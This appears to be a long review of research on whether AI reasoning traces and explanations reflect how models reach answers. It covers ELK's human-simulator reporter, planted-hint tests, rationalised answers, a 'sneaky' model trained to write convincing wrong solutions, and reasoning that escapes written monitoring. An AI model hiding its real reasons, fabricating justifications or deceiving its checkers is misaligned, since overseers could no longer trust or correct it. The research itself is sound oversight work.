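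Nobody is bilingual in neuralese and English, and no text exists in both. But people can play the same games as the agents, so the two sets of messages concern the same situations. Andreas and colleagues treat a message and a phrase as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They work out those beliefs from how often speakers send each message in each situation. If a message gives situation x the probability p(x), and a phrase gives it the probability q(x), the distance between them is

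D = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all situations. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest average D over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur.

In a version of the paper's example, there are three equally likely shapes: one with few sides, a hexagon, and one with many sides. The agent has a message that it sends only for the hexagon, while people have only the words "few" and "many". A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so D is log₂ 2, or 1. If people sometimes use the words carelessly, and a listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of one in twenty, D is log₂ 20, or about 4.3. "Many" is the better translation because its D is lower. Its D of 1 measures what the translation loses,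 since the listener still has to guess between two shapes.

Now suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. If the listener hears "few" for the hexagon, they will pull the right lever, but if they hear "many", they may not. A translator who cares only about the result should therefore describe the hexagon as having few sides, which is false. This is a more extreme form of the problem with Nida's hearty handshake. Andreas and colleagues prefer the translation that gives the listener accurate beliefs, even if the listener may then pull the wrong lever, because they want users both to understand the system and to work with it.

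They also prove a limit on how much reward the listener can lose from that choice. For rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who makes the best use of a translation loses at most √(2D) on average, with D measured in natural logarithms. A D of 0.02 means a loss of at most 0.2. The guarantee is useful only when a good translation exists. In the hexagon example, D is 0.69 on this scale and the limit is about 1.18, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1.

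In the driving game, the translations were not very good. Using them, a simulated human listener correctly identified which of two situations an agent was in 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent using random translations. The same listener scored 77 percent with messages from real people, and the agents scored 85 percent with each other. The translations worked much better for naming colors, where the listener scored slightly higher with translated messages than with human ones.

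The method doesn't solve Quine's problem. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are true in the same situations, so the distance between them is zero, and for these games it doesn't matter which one the translator picks. More seriously, the method recovers what a message conveys about the agent's surroundings, which may reveal little about how the agent reached its decision. It also needs a set of possible situations to compare, and nobody has one for everything a chatbot might discuss. Verbalizers are more flexible because they write freely instead of choosing from a stock of phrases.

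### The missing diamond

Andreas and colleagues could score their translations because they knew the true situation in every game. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* deals with cases where people don't know it. The Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, uses "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check. Its standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera pointed at it. An AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and to forecast well it may have to represent what is happening in the vault. Researchers then train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

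Overseers want a direct translator, a reporter that conveys what the predictor's state represents, but they may get a human simulator. This kind of reporter works out what a person looking at the camera image would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the image fools people.

| What happened | What the camera shows | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
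|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the image | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training on human approval rewards a reporter for matching the person's answers, which both reporters do in the first two cases. In the faked case, the direct translator scores lower for telling the truth, so training favors the human simulator. Even if people could identify such cases and leave them out of the training data, the two reporters would only tie. Training would then tend to produce whichever was easier to learn, and people couldn't tell which one from the scores. More human graders wouldn't help if they all saw the same image.

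A human simulator is the extreme case of domestication, because it gives readers the account they would have written themselves. It would also score very well in a survey of how convincing people found its answers.

The Center offered prizes for ways around the problem and received 197 proposals. Some would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the image is fake. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick arbitrarily among the stories that fit the image. Other proposals would penalize reporters for relying on too many of the predictor's activations. This fails if predicting what a person will believe takes fewer activations than working out what happened.

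Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that uses interventions. Researchers would change the predictor's state just enough to reverse the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later part of the computation, and see how the reporter's other answers changed. The Center awarded prizes to proposals that got past the counterexamples it had listed so far, so a prize did not mean that a proposal solved the problem.

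The Center was looking for any conceivable way a proposal could fail, so its counterexamples don't show that trained reporters usually become human simulators. For one group of proposals, it says it would expect a mixture in practice, with something like direct translation in some places and imitation of people in others. A mixture might be harder for an overseer to deal with than a consistent human simulator, because a record of good answers would be weak evidence that the next one is good.

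### Explanations made in use

The idea of a direct translator assumes that the predictor's state has content that a reporter can get right. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) think that research on explaining AI relies too heavily on assumptions of this kind. They object to the idea that an explanation already exists inside the model and that people can find it with tools that barely affect what they find. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who argues that observer, instrument and observed thing take shape together in the act of observing. On this view, people produce explanations by using a particular tool on a particular model for some purpose. Morreale and colleagues suggest interfaces that offer several explanations, even conflicting ones, and leave users to interpret them.

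*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who face an opaque AI system with Quine's linguist, and answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from "language games", the activities in which people use them. *Concept Alignment* (2024) takes nearly the opposite lesson from Quine, arguing that a person and a chatbot can take part in the same language game without having the same concepts, so conversation alone doesn't show that they understand each other. To do that, they need a shared conceptual structure.

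The research on addition gives Morreale and colleagues some support, since the Anthropic team's map of the model depended partly on its own choices. A team with other tools might have drawn a different map, and Sutter and colleagues show how much a permissive tool can add. But the Anthropic researchers didn't choose how the model's output changed when they swapped one feature for another. An account that predicted a different output would have been wrong, even if readers found it useful. Users can reasonably choose among descriptions that make the same predictions, as they might between "rabbit" and "rabbit part", but their choice doesn't determine whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

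## Does a readable chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Researchers can seldom follow a model's computation as closely as they did for 36 + 59, so they mostly test the written reasoning by changing the question, cutting the reasoning short or restarting the model from the middle of it. They then check whether the reasoning fits the way the answer changes. It is often a poor guide to how the model reached its answer on easy questions, but a better one on questions the model can't answer without writing out its reasoning.

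### Planted hints

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint favoring a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 to argue that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful, because models followed the hints but gave other reasons for their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts later cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question and then used the hint anyway. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. The medical quiz in which a model argues for fish comes from their study.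 According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen's team put six types of hint into questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

How often models disclose a hint depends heavily on the model and the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models with three hints: a professor's opinion, the answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option after examples in which they had marked the right answer. For every combination of model and hint, when the model switched its answer after seeing the hint, at least 80 percent of the traces didn't mention the hint. For the metadata and the squares, nearly all of them omitted it. Two larger models disclosed hints somewhat more often, but even in their best case about 65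 percent of the traces omitted the hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found much higher disclosure rates on GPQA, with 89.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Some of this spread may come from the grading. A second model usually decides whether a trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava compared their grader's verdicts with their own and found 80 percent agreement, but high agreement is easy to achieve when few traces mention a hint. The grader found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real.

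### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava have a more basic objection to hint tests, which is that leaving something out differs from misreporting it. To stay short, a trace can give some of the model's real reasons and omit the hint. They would call such a trace incomplete. (Jerome could have said the same about the bishop's missing title.)

If models omit hints only to save space, they should mention them in some runs and not in others. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a batch of a given size mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for gemma-3-4b-it was close to 90 percent in batches of 16.

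That test is easy to pass. If a model mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its traces, a batch of 16 has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one mention, but an overseer normally reads one trace. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the complaint that they are picking out lucky runs, and reply that luck should help with every kind of hint, whereas larger batches made little difference for the small models with the metadata and squares hints. But larger batches would also make little difference for a hint that a model almost never mentions, so this is weak evidence against the complaint.

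Their other experiments are stronger, because they test whether a trace that omits the hint still affects the answer. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one of them. In another, they took a hinted trace that never mentions the professor, attached it to the original question without the hint, and measured how much likelier the hinted answer became. With x for the original question, c for the trace the model first wrote, c′ for the trace it wrote after seeing the hint, and p for the probability of the hinted answer, the effect is

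p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

averaged over questions. It was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. For one model, on two of the sets, it was larger than the effect of adding the hint to the question and keeping the old trace.

So these traces influence the answer, and part of the hint's effect comes through them. But they don't tell a reader about the hint. The case for fish may well have pushed the model further toward fish, yet reading it doesn't explain why the model took up that case.

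Jia and colleagues count a trace as faithful only if it is sufficient, complete and necessary. For a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A, the trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning that H(A|C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, meaning that I(P;A|C), the information P and A share given C, is close to zero. It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Jia and colleagues treat a hint that the trace doesn't mention as a typical failure of completeness.

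However, a trace could meet all three conditions and still hide the hint. I(P;A|C) cannot exceed H(A|C), so any trace that leaves no doubt about the answer, such as a long argument that ends in "fish", is complete. If the model then depends on that argument, the trace is also necessary. The conditions describe how information about the answer travels, but an overseer may want to know where the argument came from.

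Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. That seems right as a point about what "faithful" means, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a trace that omits the decisive reason can mislead a reader even if every sentence in it is true.

Asking a model afterwards how it reached its answer doesn't seem to produce a reliable account either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, which supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that traces matter. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models failed to disclose the most extreme insertions more than 90 percent of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

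### Opposite questions, same answer

Few real questions contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces in unaltered questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked the same questions with the two swapped. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair.

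In one pair of questions, researchers first asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, so the answer is no. They then asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model again placed one in Argentina and the other in India, but argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first in 99 percent of runs and to the second in 63 percent. The second argument is a bit odd, but a reader who saw only that trace could not tell that the model applies a different standard when the names come in the other order.

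Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs, gave them to 15 models from six developers and collected ten responses to each question. Because models also make ordinary mistakes, the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, its answers had to lean toward yes or no across that whole type of question, and its wrong answers had to match that lean.

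| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure amounts to two pairs and comes from the model with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. With a limit of 64,000, the model did slightly worse. On some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, it kept writing under the higher one until it had made up a reason for yes or no.

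Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean toward an answer first and then justify it. In some pairs, a model gave a film one release date in the first trace and a different date in the second, each time choosing the date that suited its answer. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from the model's activations before the trace began. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the lean comes first. Swapping the names might change which facts the model recalls, and honest reasoning from different facts could look much the same.

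The researchers found a different problem in hard mathematics. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a step that didn't follow, then presented the result as if they had proved it. When shown that step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical.

The low rates for the newer models are good news, but this test detects a false account only if it leads to contradictory answers. It therefore doesn't show that 99.96 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces are faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would pass such a test, because the schoolbook method gives 95 whichever number comes first. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this limit. They call what they measure behavioral faithfulness, and say it is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal process.

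### Writing on after the answer

A model may also reach its answer earlier than its trace suggests. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after the full trace, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this method with two others on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given point in the trace. They also gave the text up to that point to another model, which had to report the answer reached so far, or that there wasn't one yet. If the probe can predict the answer much earlier than the model reading the text can, the text is leaving out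 information that the activations already contain.

On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reading model became accurate only later. On the hardest part of GPQA, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reading model's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

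One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90 percent confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not move. Across MMLU, most of the text the model wrote was unnecessary for getting the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident, it used 68 percent fewer tokens and kept 97 percent of its performance.

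The experiments don't establish that the model is putting on a show for an audience, as the word "theater" suggests. Boppana and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for right answers, so a model isn't penalized for writing too much or for failing to mention that it was sure from the start. An early answer also doesn't make the later text false. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and a model that recalls a fact could go on to give its real grounds for believing it. But the reader misjudges how confident the model was, which might matter a good deal to a doctor or an engineer relying on the answer.

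Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden realization, and found that they tend to mark real uncertainty. Such moments made up about 2.0 percent of the steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90 percent confidence throughout, compared with 4.5 percent in other traces. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about how Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

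The paper's abstract says these reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal belief shifts a lot, but a ratio of roughly two to one supports a weaker claim. The researchers also found no consistent order between the written change of mind and the internal one. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, but for GPT-OSS they tended to come before it, and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two. An overseer can take "wait, let me reconsider" as a modest sign that the model is unsure of its answer, but not as a record of when it changed its mind.

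### Which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps and then tested whether a reader could identify the important ones from the text. They borrow a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Let s be the question together with every step the model has written so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will end with the answer it originally gave. Q(s,a) is the same probability after the model has added step a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

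A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. Du and colleagues estimate them by restarting the model from the same point 50 times, letting it write a fresh continuation each time, and counting how many continuations end in the original answer. If 30 of 50 do so before a step and 40 of 50 after it, the estimated advantage is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. (They can also count correct answers instead, which measures whether a step helps the model get the problem right.)

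The main example is a trace for a competition geometry problem, in which two sentences that look like the same sort of careful self-checking have different effects on the probability of the model's final answer. In the first, the model writes, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and decides to check again. This has no effect on the probability. Some 85 steps later it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This time it finds a wrong sign in the position of one point, and the probability rises from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

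With 50 continuations, an estimate near one half is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and a trace can have hundreds of steps, so some steps will seem important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for changes that last over many steps. They called a step consequential if they could be 95 percent sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

They applied this to three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using 180 mathematics problems and ten responses per problem. For the smallest model, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential. In its correct solutions, steps that dealt with uncertainty or checked its own work were rare, but they were more likely to be consequential than any other kind. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding about backtracking. In its wrong solutions, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely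 to be consequential. Apparently the model often produces a wrong answer at the end instead of reaching it through the earlier steps.

Du and colleagues then asked other models to identify the consequential steps by reading the trace. They scored these judges on how many consequential steps they found and how many of their choices were right. Without special training, even the best judge got about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the estimates, and about a sixth on a held-out set of competition problems.

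Training helped, but unevenly. The researchers trained models, called critics, on thousands of measured steps to predict which steps matter, then checked the 0.5 percent of steps each critic ranked highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60 percent of these steps were consequential, close to the maximum the noise allowed. In correct solutions, only 8 to 16 percent were, though about 72 percent was possible. Critics also did much worse with correct solutions on the separate competition problems. The result for wrong solutions may overstate the critics' ability, since a critic can do well on them by always picking the final answer.

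This is unfortunate for overseers, because they would most like to know which idea led to a solution when the solution is correct. Overseers who can find a blunder by reading the chain of thought may still learn very little from it about why a good answer is good.

The method can also be applied to hint tests. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong, sometimes adding an opinion as a hint. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58 percent without the opinion and 15 percent with it. So in most of the hinted traces, no step made much difference, including any step that mentioned the opinion. A trace can therefore disclose a hint without containing any reasoning that changed the outcome, which is another reason not to treat disclosure as the whole of faithfulness.

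However, advantage can miss steps that the model needs, a limitation Du and colleagues discuss. Suppose a model always works out a certain intermediate result correctly. Every continuation will then include that result, so the step that writes it down has an advantage of zero, even if the model could not finish without it. Similarly, someone who always gets long division right still needs to write out the steps, even though a correct answer was already likely before they started writing.

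When Du and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B use its thinking mode, in which it writes a much longer trace, the share of responses that were likely from the first step to end correctly rose from 24 to 61 percent. They say these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The figures show that the outcome is predictable, but the model may still have to work through the steps to reach it. Boppana and colleagues' forced answers are better evidence that a model already has its answer, because the model must respond without writing the rest of its reasoning.

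The study is also narrow. Nearly all the traces are about mathematics, the models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and it leaves out the longest thinking-mode traces because of the cost. The critics were all models, so a good mathematician might do better. Still, the critics had far more practice than any human reader is likely to get, and larger critics did hardly better than small ones. That suggests much of the missing information isn't in the text.

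### Easy and hard problems

Du and colleagues also found that written steps matter more when the problem is harder. Fewer responses contained a consequential step on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than on AIME, a demanding competition, where almost every response had at least one. Boppana and colleagues' contrast between MMLU and GPQA supports this, as does their finding that smaller models, for which the same questions are harder, revealed their answers with less delay. A model has to use the trace for its working when it can't find the answer in a few passes through its layers, but otherwise it can write almost anything after finding the answer.

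A readable trace is therefore most informative about problems near the limit of what the model can do, but that limit is rising. The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, because models that predicted text better also reasoned better without writing anything down.

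## Does making reasoning easier to read change the reasoning?

A model's reasoning trace is most likely to contain its real working when the problem is hard. But developers usually train models on hard problems by rewarding correct answers, regardless of whether the working is in good English, clipped notes or a mix of two languages. They can also reward readable prose, but this may change the reasoning as well as the wording, because the model uses the trace to reach its answer.

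### A reward for right answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with almost no guidance about how to reason. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. The researchers skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions because they suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit it.

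During training, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. If attempt i earned the reward r(i), its advantage was

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the markers correctly. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a Chinese phrase in the middle of a correct English solution becomes more likely along with the algebra around it, whether or not the phrase helped.

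The model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its earlier training. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

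A thousand-word trace with 50 Chinese words scores 0.95 if the target is English. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a page of meaningless English would score 1. When DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 traces for further training, it also threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

The researchers trained a much smaller model with and without the language reward to test whether the reward hurt performance. Without it, the model drifted further from the target language as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, math scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable traces.

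The version of the report published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also includes a table of the large model's scores at each stage. The scores are percentages on AIME, the science questions of GPQA, a Chinese mathematics olympiad and a set of programming problems.

| Stage | AIME | Olympiad | GPQA | Programming |
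|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After imitating readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After training with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The AIME score fell by almost 19 points when the model learned to imitate readable traces. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and the model recovered most of the loss in the next stage, even though the language reward applied then. The final model still did worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad and GPQA, but much better at programming. DeepSeek changed so much else between stages that we can't tell from these scores how much making the traces readable hurt performance. The test on the small model isolates the effect of the language reward, but large models may respond differently.

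### English, Chinese or the user's language

An overseer who reads only Thai can do little with an English reasoning trace, however fluent it is. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. On AIME questions, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 used the requested language only 46 percent of the time. When asked to reason in French, it nearly always used English.

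The researchers then wrote the first sentence of each trace themselves, saying in the requested language that the model would think in that language. This raised the model's use of the right language to 98 percent, but its accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent. On easier school-level problems, its accuracy did not fall. Training a smaller model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu also made it more likely to use the requested language, but again reduced its accuracy.

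Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, where restricting what a model could write sometimes made it more accurate. They used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and blocked every token outside a chosen script. When three models had to reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script, their accuracy rose by 44 to 115 percent. Models were also more accurate on Arabic and Japanese puzzles when they reasoned in Latin or Chinese script, and least accurate when they used the puzzle's own script. Accuracy fell when they had to reason about English or French puzzles in Chinese script, or about Chinese puzzles in Latin script.

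The two results largely agree. Qi and colleagues pushed models toward the user's language, while Wang and colleagues got their gains by pushing them toward the scripts of English and Chinese, which dominate the training text. (The second study doesn't properly test French, because a model confined to the Latin alphabet can still slip into English.) Both found that models reason better in the languages they were trained on most, so speakers of many other languages have to choose between weaker reasoning they can read and stronger reasoning they can't. They could have the stronger trace translated, but they would then depend on the translator as well as the trace.

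Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of which language the models use internally. They took activations from the middle layers, scored every token as the last layer normally would, and noted the script of the top token. For Hindi puzzles in one model, Latin script dominated until the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the trace. This suggests that mixed language in the trace is a clue to the model's processing, and that an all-Hindi trace would hide that clue. The clue is very rough, though, because the top token is a crude summary of the activations, and Latin script could increase with difficulty in both places without one causing the other.

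Preventing a model from mixing languages can lower or raise its accuracy, depending on the problems. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese-English model that mixed languages in 77.4 percent of its answers to a set of mathematics problems posed in Chinese. When they blocked English words, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers think the model performs better on such problems in Chinese but habitually switches to English.

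Some of the switches have obvious advantages. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined", which takes one token. The two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one can also mean "meaningless". Blocking English removes these terms along with any real bilingual reasoning, and it also forces the model to write in a way it was not trained to, so the 5.6 points may overstate what mixing languages contributes.

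Li and colleagues also found that a smaller model mixed languages more and more during training, and that its mixed attempts tended to do better than its monolingual ones, which fits DeepSeek's account. But when they compared DeepSeek's own models, R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9 percent of the Chinese problems and R1, which was trained with a language reward, did so on 27.1 percent, which doesn't fit. They suggest the mismatch may arise because they always took the model's most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled.

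A reasoning trace that mixes languages can read smoothly and still use the wrong words. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models and had another model rate how natural the language switches were and how accurate the terms were. Accurate terms were associated with right answers, and natural-sounding switches with wrong ones. Traces written for Burmese questions, for example, tended to be fluent but inaccurate. These are only correlations, and the rater's fluency scores matched human scores only moderately well, but the results give overseers little reason to trust a trace more because it reads smoothly.

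### Legible to whom?

Developers can also train for legibility more directly, by rewarding a model when a reader can check its work. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024, before reasoning models were common. They found that training a model only for right answers to school math problems could make its solutions harder to check. They therefore trained it against a smaller model, the verifier, whose task was to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained a "helpful" version of the large model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that it would also accept.

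As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful version also solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. The experiment is old for this field and its problems are easy for current models, so we can infer little about today's models from the size of that loss. It is more worrying that the sneaky version improved, because this shows that a model can also learn to write wrong solutions that people find hard to fault.

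In newer models, good reasoning isn't always legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models longer and longer openings of a strong model's trace and had them finish the problem each time. A strong model scores higher the more often the weak models reach the right answer, averaged over all the lengths.

Of the 12 models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came 11th on this measure. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong. The second most accurate model, a smaller one from the same OpenAI family, came ninth, but the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and legibility was −0.39, so more accurate models had only a fairly weak tendency to be less legible.

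Roytburg and colleagues then asked a weak model to judge whether mathematics traces had reached the right answer, using the strong models' actual mistakes. Its score for catching errors without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 0.80 with Kimi's. On the science questions, the advantage of legible traces disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak model lacked the scientific knowledge to check the traces.

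Length may explain why people and weak models could disagree about what is legible. Weak models generally did better with long traces, which spell out steps that short traces skip, but people might well prefer the short ones. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would also do better with long traces.

### Shorthand, drift or damage

It helps to work out how a strange passage got into a reasoning trace before changing it. The passage may be the model's private shorthand, which a glossary would explain. It may contain a familiar word that the model has gradually come to use in a new sense. Or an error may have scrambled the text. Researchers have mistaken one of these causes for another.

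In 2025 Arun Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that several models, including DeepSeek-R1, often wrote reasoning traces nobody could follow. He gave R1 100 science questions from GPQA without the answer options, sampled three responses to each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible the traces were. R1's traces averaged 4.3, and 29.4 percent scored above 7. One contained the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Traces like this would be a serious problem for overseers if they showed how R1 normally reasoned.

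The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and found its traces long but perfectly readable. R1's weights, the numbers that define the model, are public, and many companies host copies. Nostalgebraist suspected that the illegible traces came from a company that had set up its copy badly, and called them "token soup" because the words looked almost randomly chosen. Jose replied that he remembered the readable traces coming from providers that ran compressed copies of the model, so he had assumed the illegible ones were authentic.

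In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same questions and judge but a different hosting provider. As far as the records show, both providers used the same compressed number format. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no new trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 percent. On the questions that had produced the least legible traces, the original provider's copy of the model was wrong 78 percent of the time and the new provider's copy 48 percent.

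The copy that wrote readable English also gave better answers, which matters more than its better prose. If the strange text had been an efficient private language, this copy should have done worse, so the result suggests that the other copy was damaged. Nostalgebraist couldn't compare either copy with DeepSeek's own, because the company no longer offered R1.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have checked how capable each provider's copy was instead of relying on its label. He still argues that illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more, and that an overseer would still have trouble reading it. When he sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions, he found little overall relation between legibility and correctness. Nostalgebraist agreed that the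 rerun compares illegible reasoning only with legible reasoning, not with stopping early.

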